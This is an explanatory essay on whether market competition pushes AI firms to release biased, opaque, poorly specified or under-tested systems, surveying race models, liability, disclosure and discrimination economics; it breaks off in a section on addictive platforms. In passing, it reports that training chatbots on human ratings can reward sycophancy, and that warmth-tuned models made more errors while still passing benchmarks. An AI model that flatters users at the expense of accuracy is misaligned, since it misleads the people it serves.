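# Competitive pressure in AI markets and the deployment of biased, opaque and poorly specified systems

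## What competitive pressure means and which failures are at issue

Competitive pressure in artificial intelligence (AI) markets is the loss of customers, revenue, staff or investment that a firm expects if it moves more slowly or spends more on precautions than its rivals. Researchers, policymakers and some heads of AI companies argue that this pressure leads firms to release systems that treat some groups unfairly, that nobody can explain, that pursue badly chosen goals, or that hardly anyone has tested. The claim covers companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build general-purpose models, as well as the banks, employers, hospitals and shops that use AI in their own business.

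In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a "race to the bottom", in which each company takes less care because the others do, can make the risks of AI more acute. He attributed the race to commercial incentives, but also described Anthropic's aim as getting companies to compete on safety. Competition might therefore make AI systems safer or less safe, yet some common definitions of the problem include only the harmful effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on the judgements of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race for advantage among developers or states, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Because this definition already includes the harm, researchers cannot use it to test whether competition causes that harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how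 the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same wording and quotes a remark from Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, that some vendors "may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. The remark is weak evidence because it is a supplier's warning about unnamed other suppliers, but it suggests that the worry is common inside the industry too.

### How the pressure reaches a firm

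Competitive pressure reaches AI developers most directly through their customers. In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models after customers had complained that the earlier ones refused too many legitimate requests. According to company figures reported in Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the safeguards would now intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data for safety monitoring, and it now introduced a system meant to monitor use without storing the data. Neither change proves that Anthropic became less careful, since blocking a harmless question protects nobody. OpenAI, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public, became more cautious at the same time. It limited the strongest hacking abilities of its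 Astra model to trusted testers and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

Losing customers soon affects a company's revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, notes that the company's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and treats this as a slowdown. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when rival models were better in practice and to customers' trouble with the data storage rule. If that reading is right, the rule, a safety measure, cost Anthropic sales within months.

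Startups also depend on investors to survive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a startup which fails to gain ground on competitors, or to grow as fast as it promised, can stall and lose its backers. High valuations do not remove that fear. The paper argues that the need to survive probably compounds the effect of rivalry and pushes firms' level of care further below what is efficient, especially for rare but very large losses.

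Companies can also lose staff. A trade commentary, *what if anthropic is right*, predicts that if a company unilaterally stopped developing advanced models, its engineers would "follow opportunity" elsewhere, and its capital and customers would leave too. But employees can also push a company towards caution. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that workers at technology companies have shown how much they care about the social effects of what they build.

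The last channel is the advantage of being first to market. A company that arrives early can patent its inventions, secure scarce talent and data, and win users who then find it hard to switch. The costs of AI strengthen the incentive to be first. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from independent experts, training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one more query was believed to cost a few cents. A leader with these costs can serve an enormous market cheaply, and the runner-up may struggle to recover its investment. The size of the advantage is uncertain. Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that latecomers often do better because they copy the pioneer's research and know more about the market and its rules. They present their own argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic case, in which being first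 matters at least moderately.

### The four failures

A model is biased if its errors or outcomes systematically disadvantage one group of people more than another without justification. For example, a voice assistant might constantly misunderstand speakers with one regional accent but rarely anyone else.

A decision system is opaque when the people it affects, its users or outside reviewers cannot inspect its decisions or have them explained. An example is bank software that turns down a loan for reasons that neither the applicant nor the clerk can discover. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 distinguishes algorithmic transparency, which is how far anyone can know which factors shaped an output, from institutional transparency, which is how much the company discloses about its data, design and decisions. The distinction matters for blame because even developers often cannot say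 why a large model produced a given answer, whereas companies choose whether to withhold test results.

An objective given to a system or a team is poorly specified when it leaves out or distorts what the designers or users want. Such an objective is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. For example, a call centre that rewards its staff for short calls will get short calls, but many customers' problems will go unsolved. Similarly, developers often train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. People rate agreement highly, so this training can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

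Lax oversight means testing, monitoring or human review that is too weak to catch foreseeable failures before or after release. An example is a shop that puts a chatbot on its website without testing it on the refund questions its customers ask every day.

These failures can conceal one another. An applicant who receives an unexplained refusal from the bank can't tell from that one decision whether the system is biased. Detecting bias requires comparing the outcomes of many applicants, and an opaque system keeps the necessary records and reasons out of reach. Weak testing can similarly hide a bad objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering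 unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. A company that relied on those benchmarks would have missed the increase in errors.

A firm under pressure can therefore sell a biased or poorly specified system without deciding to, by shortening the testing that would have found the fault.

### Why a market may let them pass

In an ordinary market, buyers avoid products they know to be bad. One obstacle to this in AI is that buyers often cannot tell a good system from a bad one, even after using it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured how people choose under these conditions. Its 330 participants each made thirty decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a skin image showed signs of cancer. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good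 systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, and three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. Participants who saw only the systems' names delegated too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad, and they learned little from feedback. Accuracy labels helped a great deal, even though a third of the bad systems carried a favourable label. The gain was enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems.

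The payoffs in this experiment also show how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, so a good system was worth 27 coins per decision on average and a bad one 4.5. If six in ten systems are bad, a buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay no more than 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins. If a good system costs more than that to supply, its maker withdraws. The share of bad systems then rises, buyers offer less, and the next-best maker withdraws too. Economists call this a market for lemons. Erlei and colleagues held the price fixed and had no real sellers, so they observed only how buyers behaved.

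Another obstacle is that a firm's choice may harm people who are not party to the sale. Such harm is called an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Bias in the software is more likely to hurt the defendant than the authority that bought it, and the authority may be quite satisfied with it.

Harm may also appear late, when it may be impossible to trace, and firms tend to spend too little on preventing distant losses that nobody can quantify. Bengio and colleagues add that responsibility for an AI system is spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user, so it is unclear who would be legally liable.

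None of these obstacles depends on rivalry. A monopolist whose buyers cannot judge quality also escapes punishment for poor quality. Rivalry may add a penalty for delay, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a trade-off between speed and safety. A company that holds back a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, so firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may find themselves at a disadvantage. This cautious wording is warranted, since the previous edition of the report, from 2025, acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. That edition based its concern on economic theory and on other industries, including early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares low. But it also noted that a company that releases a risky model may lose its users'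 trust, which over the long run could matter more than a few months' lead.

### The causal question

Competition caused a failure if the same firm, facing less competition, would have released a better system, released it later, or not released it at all. This alternative, the counterfactual, is unobserved. Askell and colleagues rely on it when they argue that companies in a race will invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would, because speed is worth more to a firm with rivals close behind.

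However, the effect of less competition depends on whether rivals are delayed or shut out for good. A company certain to be first, but expecting rivals later, still has a reputation to protect and can take its time. One that could keep all rivals out permanently would have less reason to please its customers, and Askell and colleagues concede in a note that this would probably weaken the market's incentives for care, without removing them. Rivalry can even raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that competing firms which build on a shared AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, although the supplier of the AI model may invest too little. The result assumes that those firms face penalties or lost reputation after accidents, so it leaves out harm to third parties for which they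 face neither. The pharmaceutical industry also rewards speed but has not raced to the bottom on safety, which Askell and colleagues attribute mainly to regulation, liability and market forces that make companies pay for unsafe products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that the effect of competition has to be established separately for each setting.

Other causes produce the same failures and are easy to mistake for competition. One is cost-cutting. Testing takes money and staff, so a monopolist gains from doing less of it just as a competitor does. Public agencies, which have no rivals, have also deployed harmful systems. Market dominance can also make a company careless. If a company becomes so important that a government would have to rescue it, its managers may take larger risks, though the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls the evidence for this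 effect mixed.

A firm may also test too little out of ignorance. If it sincerely overestimates the safety of its product, it will do this whether or not it has competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) distinguishes such ignorance from rivalry, in which people understand the risk and take it because falling behind looks worse. In real companies the two are hard to separate, since a firm that skips tests to save time will not know what they would have found. Records of what managers were told, and when, are therefore better evidence than their later statements.

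Some failures also stem from technical difficulty. Nobody can yet fully explain a large model's output or write a training objective that captures everything its developers intend. A firm without rivals would face the same problems, but it could wait, limit the system's use, or choose a simpler method that people can inspect. When nobody can fix a flaw, competition can explain only the decision to deploy the system despite it.

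Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of this question. Formal models show under which assumptions rivalry would make companies less careful. Experiments can vary rivalry while holding other conditions constant, but they use volunteers or AI agents in place of companies. Industry statistics compare real firms with many rivals to firms with few, but the two groups may differ in other ways. An audit, a structured test of a system for errors, bias or missing information, can establish that a product is faulty but seldom why. Court and company records sometimes preserve the reasons managers gave at the time, but only for cases that came to light. Surveys collect the beliefs of people close to the decisions, who may be well informed but may also prefer to blame the competition.

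## Models of rivals choosing between speed and care

Economists study competitive pressure with games, which are mathematical models of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one affects the result.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are about to release competing AI products, and each can either test fully or ship early. If both test fully, each earns 10. If only one ships early, it wins customers from the other and earns 14, while the slower firm earns 4. If both ship early, neither gains a lead, both have to fix faults after release, and each earns 7.

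| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A ships early** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B tests, A earns 14 by shipping early and 10 by testing. If B ships early, A earns 7 by shipping early and 4 by testing. A therefore earns more by shipping early, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both ship early and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and its outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can earn more by changing only its own choice.

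A single owner of both firms would have both test, because their joint earnings are 20 if both test, 18 if one ships early and 14 if both do. Rivalry therefore causes the poor testing in this example, but only because early release lowers the firms' joint earnings. If the harm fell only on outsiders who could not claim compensation, a monopolist might skip the tests too.

If a firm that ships early expects to pay 5 in compensation, for example because it has a one in ten chance of owing damages of 50, shipping early earns 9 against a rival that tests and 2 against a rival that ships early. Testing still earns 10 and 4, so it is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Any expected liability above 4 has this effect. If the expected liability is below 3, both firms still ship early. Between 3 and 4, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one tests and the other ships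 early.

All this assumes that the firm can pay. A startup with assets of 20 can lose at most 20, not 50, so a one in ten chance of liability has an expected cost of only 2, and the startup ships early despite the liability. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of this effect from research on environmental damage. Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive to be careful, because the firm pays for its risk in advance through premiums. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charges accordingly.

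### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled any number of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

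In the simplest version no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that reduces its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The price is a greater risk of disaster if it does win, which comes to ε times its 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at se/μ = 1/n, so that

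s = μ/(en),

or complete safety where this formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5 and the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A higher μ, which means that ability counts for more relative to corner-cutting, also lowers the risk.

Information turns out to be dangerous in this model. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk at all when nobody knows any abilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when all abilities are public. In the public case the leader can see exactly how far ahead it is. It takes only as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake it by taking more risk, so a narrow lead means little care. (People who played a laboratory race behaved rather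 differently: in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, those who lagged were the more inclined to choose the unsafe option.)

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. At μ = 1, where ability matters much less, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

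The model is less informative about what a firm would do without rivals. In the model, care only slows a team down, so a lone team, certain to win, would choose complete safety. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't evidence about how monopolies behave. Armstrong and colleagues left out the financial cost of testing, which gives even a monopolist a reason to test too little.

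### Races with many rounds

Companies usually compete over a series of products. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race of W rounds. Each round brings a modest benefit, and the developer that finishes first wins a far larger prize, B. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have earned. A third type starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. The paper works out how behaviour spreads in a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than assuming that developers calculate perfectly.

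When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else and the outcome depends on two thresholds. If everybody is unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but lose it with probability p. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety only at a higher risk, when p > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers stay careful because of the danger to themselves. Between the two thresholds, everyone ends up unsafe, although all would earn more if all were safe. This middle zone grows with the number of competitors, since a larger group is more likely to contain one unsafe developer, who then wins. With many teams, the zone where safety prevails unaided disappears.

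Developers have less reason to neglect safety in a long race, because the income from each round matters more when the prize is far off. Safe developers then do well unless both the risk of disaster and the chance of getting caught are small. A developer caught being unsafe loses that round's income, which can be decisive in a long race but is trivial compared with the prize in a short one. Inspections with small penalties would therefore do little in a short race for market dominance.

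Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in some races. That advice depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average earnings. Their main model puts the whole loss from a disaster on the unsafe developer, and an extension spreads it over the other racers. Neither version includes harm to people outside the race, such as a borrower wrongly turned down by a hastily built credit model.

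In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed, which makes profits grow faster, or pace themselves by going no faster than safety research allows, which avoids the disaster. For the two firms together, pacing is worth more when the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, exceeds the profit growth they give up by slowing down, which is (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's progress.

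When the two firms decide separately, they do not always choose what they would prefer jointly. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both are possible, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Competitors can therefore restrain one another without a regulator if the disaster would hurt them badly enough.

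Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but the two models differ in whether firms can react to each other. Armstrong's teams choose their level of care once, so the leader only learns from extra information how little care it can get away with. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time, and a firm that secretly speeds up can build a large lead before its rival responds. The assumption that firms can react is probably closer to the situation of companies that release several models a year. But the ability to react supports restraint only if companies can see what their rivals are developing, and they often keep their most advanced models private.

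### How much of the haste is due to rivalry

Most of these models give only the direction of an effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate its size for three leading AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a shared limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend it to 69 months. In the main scenario, the limit lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

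Gan separates two reasons for the haste. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of commercial leadership (the contest), and each company bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds (the shared-risk problem). Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared-risk problem is removed first, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, this average falls to 44%.

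These percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies would choose to put half their computing power into research, and so attributed to the contest any haste that the other motives didn't explain. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong or weak, would produce the assumed behaviour.

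Gan's comparison of policies is more useful, though it rests on the same assumed risks. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to leave the race as fast as it was. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

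### A market in which accidents cost the seller money

Competition can push safety spending up in the supply chain that Tsoy models, where several firms build products on one provider's large language model. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events unfold in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
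2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, for example with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

The last stage is Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose quantities and prices settle at the level where customers buy everything on offer. A firm's cost per unit is

c = a + b/n^β,

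where n is the amount of useful safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the extra cost from accidents, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. With a = 20, b = 4 and β = 0.5, for example, 100 units of data give a cost of 20.4, 400 units give 20.2, and 1,600 units give 20.1. Each further reduction requires far more data than the last.

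A safer product therefore has a lower cost, and a firm with lower costs can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas imply that two firms aim for a level of safety training 15% above the one that would maximise total profit, and five firms aim for a level 53% above it.

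In the same example, each firm aims for about 17% less safety training when there are five firms than when there are two. With more competitors, each firm sells less, so a safer product saves it less money. The level of safety training that would maximise the firms' joint profit falls even faster. The five firms are more careful than they would be as a cartel, but for judging whether competition caused a failure, the relevant comparison is with a market that has fewer rivals, where each firm would be more careful.

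The provider, by contrast, invests more in safety as the number of firms using its model grows, because its investment benefits all of them. With enough firms, this can outweigh the reduction in their own effort. But the provider may still invest too little, because in bargaining it obtains only part of the value that its safety work creates. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately. In an extension with several providers, Tsoy finds that competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. That extension is only a sketch and does not include a race to release the next model.

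The effect of a safety rule also depends on whom it binds. A minimum standard for finished products has no effect if firms already exceed it. If the standard is stricter than their current level, they add training until they comply, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the provider's model may not make products safer, because firms can reduce their own safety work in response. Suppose a firm aims for a safety level of 100, with the provider supplying 40 and the firm adding 60. If a rule forces the provider up to 70, the firm cuts its contribution to 30 and the product is no safer. Total safety rises only once the provider's work alone exceeds 100. In Tsoy's analysis, neither rule lowers safety, but an excessively strict one could lead firms to abandon the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic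 for systems that outsiders struggle to inspect.

Making the provider liable for accidents has a similarly limited effect if it only transfers existing liability from those further down the supply chain. The provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and investment does not change. Additional liability gives everyone a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but it also lowers profits and therefore sales, which reduces the incentive to invest. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of these accidents.

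### What decides the direction of the effect

Firms in the race models and in Tsoy's model have the same motive, which economists call business stealing. They gain by taking sales or a prize from their rivals. A firm does this in a race by being fast, and in Tsoy's market by having fewer accidents, because the firms that sell the finished products bear the resulting fines and loss of reputation. Who bears the losses from accidents is therefore one of the main things that determine whether competition encourages care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes harm to customers, which can reduce a firm's sales, from harm to third parties, where the incentive to take care has to come mainly from liability. Third parties harmed by an opaque system, such as rejected job applicants, may never learn that they have a claim, which moves the expected liability of 5 in the two-firm game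 towards zero.

When customers themselves bear the harm, a firm's incentive to take care depends largely on whether they can judge quality before they buy. Buyers who would avoid an untested product affect the two-firm game in the same way as liability. If their distrust costs the early firm 5 in sales, testing is again the better reply. According to research reviewed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further care falls below the efficient level. A good reputation can partly make up for this, but less so as competition increases. When buyers can see safety and the products are close substitutes, firms may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth.

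The size of the winner's share also matters. If a firm in the two-firm game takes the whole market by shipping early against a careful rival, it earns 24 and the rival earns nothing. After the liability of 5 it keeps 19, compared with 10 for testing. If both ship early, each keeps 2, whereas a firm that tested would get nothing. Both firms therefore ship early, and the liability would have to exceed 14 to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more extreme result for a nearly winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Under some conditions, firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money, because letting a rival go first would be worse. Sufficiently high liability prevents this, and sharing the prize among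 the competitors also helps.

Tsoy's results do not extend to such races, because the model leaves out catastrophes and assumes that no firm gains enough from the technology to drive the others out of business. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race of this kind, in which firms divide limited resources between getting to AGI first and making it safe. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that merging firms could improve welfare in some circumstances, as could regulating their resources or finding ways for them to commit to restraint.

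## Models of how rivalry affects bias, openness and objectives

Race models represent care as a single quantity, but a firm can be careful about some problems and not others. Economists and computer scientists have separate models of prejudice, secrecy, badly chosen targets and inaccurate predictions. In several of these models, rivalry reduces the problem, but only under conditions that many AI markets do not meet.

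### Bias that costs money and bias that pays

Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that competition works against prejudice. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) summarises his argument as it applies to employment: employers with a "taste for discrimination" give up profit to hire the kind of worker they prefer, and competition drives discrimination out of the market in the long run.

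Suppose every worker produces goods worth 100 a day, and prejudice among employers has pushed one group's daily wage down to 80 while everyone else earns 90. An employer who refuses to hire from the underpaid group makes 10 per worker. An unprejudiced rival hires from that group and makes 20. If the rival cuts its prices so that a day's output sells for 88, it still makes 8 per worker, while the prejudiced employer loses 2 if it matches those prices. As unprejudiced firms grow, they compete for the underpaid workers and the wage gap narrows. A monopolist has no such rival, so it can keep discriminating and accept lower profits.

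In *Discrimination, Economic*, a later encyclopedia article, Becker conceded that discrimination persists and at times flourishes in competitive economies. The argument that competition reduces discrimination depends on there being enough unprejudiced employers to hire the whole group, so it works less well for a large minority than for a small one. It also depends on wages being able to fall, because an employer loses nothing by turning the group away if a minimum wage or a union agreement keeps wages up. Similarly, a landlord with fifty applicants for one flat at a fixed rent can use screening software that rejects some of them for no good reason and will still let the flat.

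Customers can be prejudiced too, and *Discrimination, Taste For*, another encyclopedia article, points out that the market does not discipline them in the same way. Firms can profit from serving customers' prejudices as long as customers will pay for it. A holiday rental site that ranks hosts by past bookings, for example, will reproduce its guests' prejudices. Rivalry makes fairness more expensive in this case, because a site that corrects its ranking may lose guests to one that does not.

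Becker's prediction, which economists have tested on lending data, concerns taste-based discrimination, in which a firm's prejudice costs it money. Much of the bias in AI systems is instead statistical discrimination, in which a firm uses group membership, or a proxy for it, because it helps predict something the firm cares about. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that competition weakens taste-based discrimination, but that policies against statistical discrimination, other than providing better information, are less well understood.

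A lending example shows why competition may leave such a proxy in place. Suppose a lender gains 10 when a borrower repays and loses 90 when a borrower defaults, so lending is profitable only if fewer than one in ten default. Its model judges applicants by district. In the north of the city 8% default, and the average loan earns 2. In the south 12% default and the average loan loses 2, so the model refuses everyone. But half of the southern applicants are reliable and default only 4% of the time, while the other half default 20% of the time. The model wrongly refuses the reliable half because of where they live. A rival that lent to everyone in the south would lose money, so competition does not drive out the biased model.

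A rival could do better by examining southern applicants to find out who is reliable. Each reliable borrower would earn it 6, or an average of 3 per applicant examined. Competition can therefore remove the bias if the examination costs less than 3 per applicant. If it costs more, no lender will pay for it, not even a monopolist charging the same interest. Rivalry may even discourage lenders from examining applicants, because if others can see whom the first lender approved and offer those people a cheaper loan, the first lender cannot recover its costs.

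Past prejudice can also distort the data a model learns from, though the direction of the distortion is hard to predict. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) contrasts the familiar idea of "bias in, bias out" with a result by Rambachan and Roth (2020), in which the algorithm favours the group that the human decision-makers disliked. This can happen when the data cover only the people who were accepted. If a prejudiced manager hired only outstanding members of a group, the group's performance records look unusually good.

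*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) argues that some blatantly unfair hiring markets pass the Becker test, which checks for discrimination by comparing a firm's gains from different groups. In these markets, firms believe in a difference between groups that does not exist.

### Why good firms might open their systems

Market pressure might make firms open about their products even without a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five companies sell systems with accuracies of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, buyers pay one coin per percentage point, and any company can prove its accuracy for free. If all of them stay silent, buyers expect the average and pay 80. The companies at 90 and 100 therefore gain by publishing. Buyers will then pay only 70, the average of the remaining three, for a system with no published accuracy, so the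 company at 80 publishes too. The company at 70 follows, because silence would earn it only 65. Buyers can then conclude that a company that publishes nothing has the worst system.

This argument applies even without rivals, since a monopolist whose customers suspected the worst of an undocumented product would also have a reason to publish. Disclosure depends on the buyers' suspicion and on three conditions that AI companies often do not meet.

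Fewer companies publish when proof is expensive. If the outside testing needed for proof costs 12 coins, the companies at 90 and 100 still publish. The other three stay silent and sell at 70, since the company at 80 would keep only 68 after paying for the test. If testing costs 30 coins, no company publishes.

Buyers must also be able to check the claims they read. Otherwise all five companies will advertise an accuracy of 100%, and buyers will learn nothing. Checking is especially hard for opaque systems, because an outsider often cannot tell whether a company's explanation of a decision describes how the system reached it. Checks need not be perfect, since even the unreliable accuracy labels in Erlei and colleagues' experiment helped buyers.

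Finally, disclosure must not help rivals copy the product. Suppose the best company can prove its system's accuracy only by revealing its method, and the resulting imitation would cost it 45 coins. It would keep 55 after publishing, less than even the worst system is worth, so it stays silent. The companies at 80 and 90 publish, while those at 60 and 70 also stay silent. Buyers pay about 77 for an undocumented system, the average of 60, 70 and 100, so the two worst companies receive more than their systems are worth. Competition causes the secrecy here, since a monopolist has no imitators to fear. An auditor who certified the accuracy without publishing the method would remove much of the problem.

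Even when all three conditions hold, firms reveal only what buyers want to know. A bank buying credit software will ask how well it predicts defaults, but has less reason to ask whether a rejected applicant could understand the decision. A supplier that cannot answer the second question therefore loses few sales. Published transparency scores measure how much AI companies disclose, but not which of these obstacles keeps them from disclosing more.

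### Measured and unmeasured work

A firm can choose a bad objective because part of what it wants is hard to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for an employer whose worker divides effort among several tasks. If the employer rewards the task it can measure, the worker puts less effort into the others. The employer may therefore do better with weak incentives, such as a fixed salary, even when it has an excellent measure of one task. It can also give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

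Suppose a team building an AI search product divides 10 units of effort between clicks, which its managers measure, and accuracy, which they do not. The value to users is the two amounts multiplied together, so an accurate answer that nobody opens is worthless, and so is a popular answer that is wrong. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If managers reward clicks and the team moves to 9 units on clicks and 1 on accuracy, the measured score rises by 80%, from 5 to 9, while the value to users falls by 64%, to 9 × 1 = 9. A mild emphasis on clicks does little harm, but the harm grows with each unit moved. The first lowers the value to users by 1, and the fourth lowers it by 7.

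The size of the loss depends on multiplying the amounts of clicks and accuracy. If users valued each separately and equally, the two would add up to 10 either way.

This failure can occur without rivalry, but rivalry can make it worse. Suppose two companies share a fixed advertising budget in proportion to their clicks. If both split their effort evenly between clicks and accuracy, each receives half the budget. A company that shifts to 9 units of effort on clicks and 1 on accuracy receives 9/14 of the budget, or 64%. Once its rival does the same, each receives half again, but the value to users has fallen from 25 to 9. A monopolist would receive the whole budget with an even split, so it would have no reason to change. If advertisers instead pay a fixed price per click, a monopolist also earns more by shifting effort to clicks, so competition is not the cause. And if users can judge accuracy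 before they choose, a company that offers a value of 25 can win them from one that offers 9.

### Competition for attention

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) examines when competition for users' time makes products worse. In the model, each platform is free to use, earns more the longer people stay, and chooses how addictive to make its service. Addictive features, such as endless scrolling or intrusive notifications, make a service less worth joining but harder to stop using after joining. Users see how addictive each platform is, decide which ones to join, and then divide their limited attention among them.

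Competition between platforms has two opposing effects. A user who can turn to another platform loses less by refusing a bad one, which pushes platforms to improve. But a platform can also take attention from its rivals by becoming more addictive. Which effect is stronger depends on how scarce attention is.

In the paper's numerical example, a user who spends attention a on a platform of addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d) and loses 0.5 for each unit of attention. The formulas give the following results for a user with little attention to spare and a user with twice as much.

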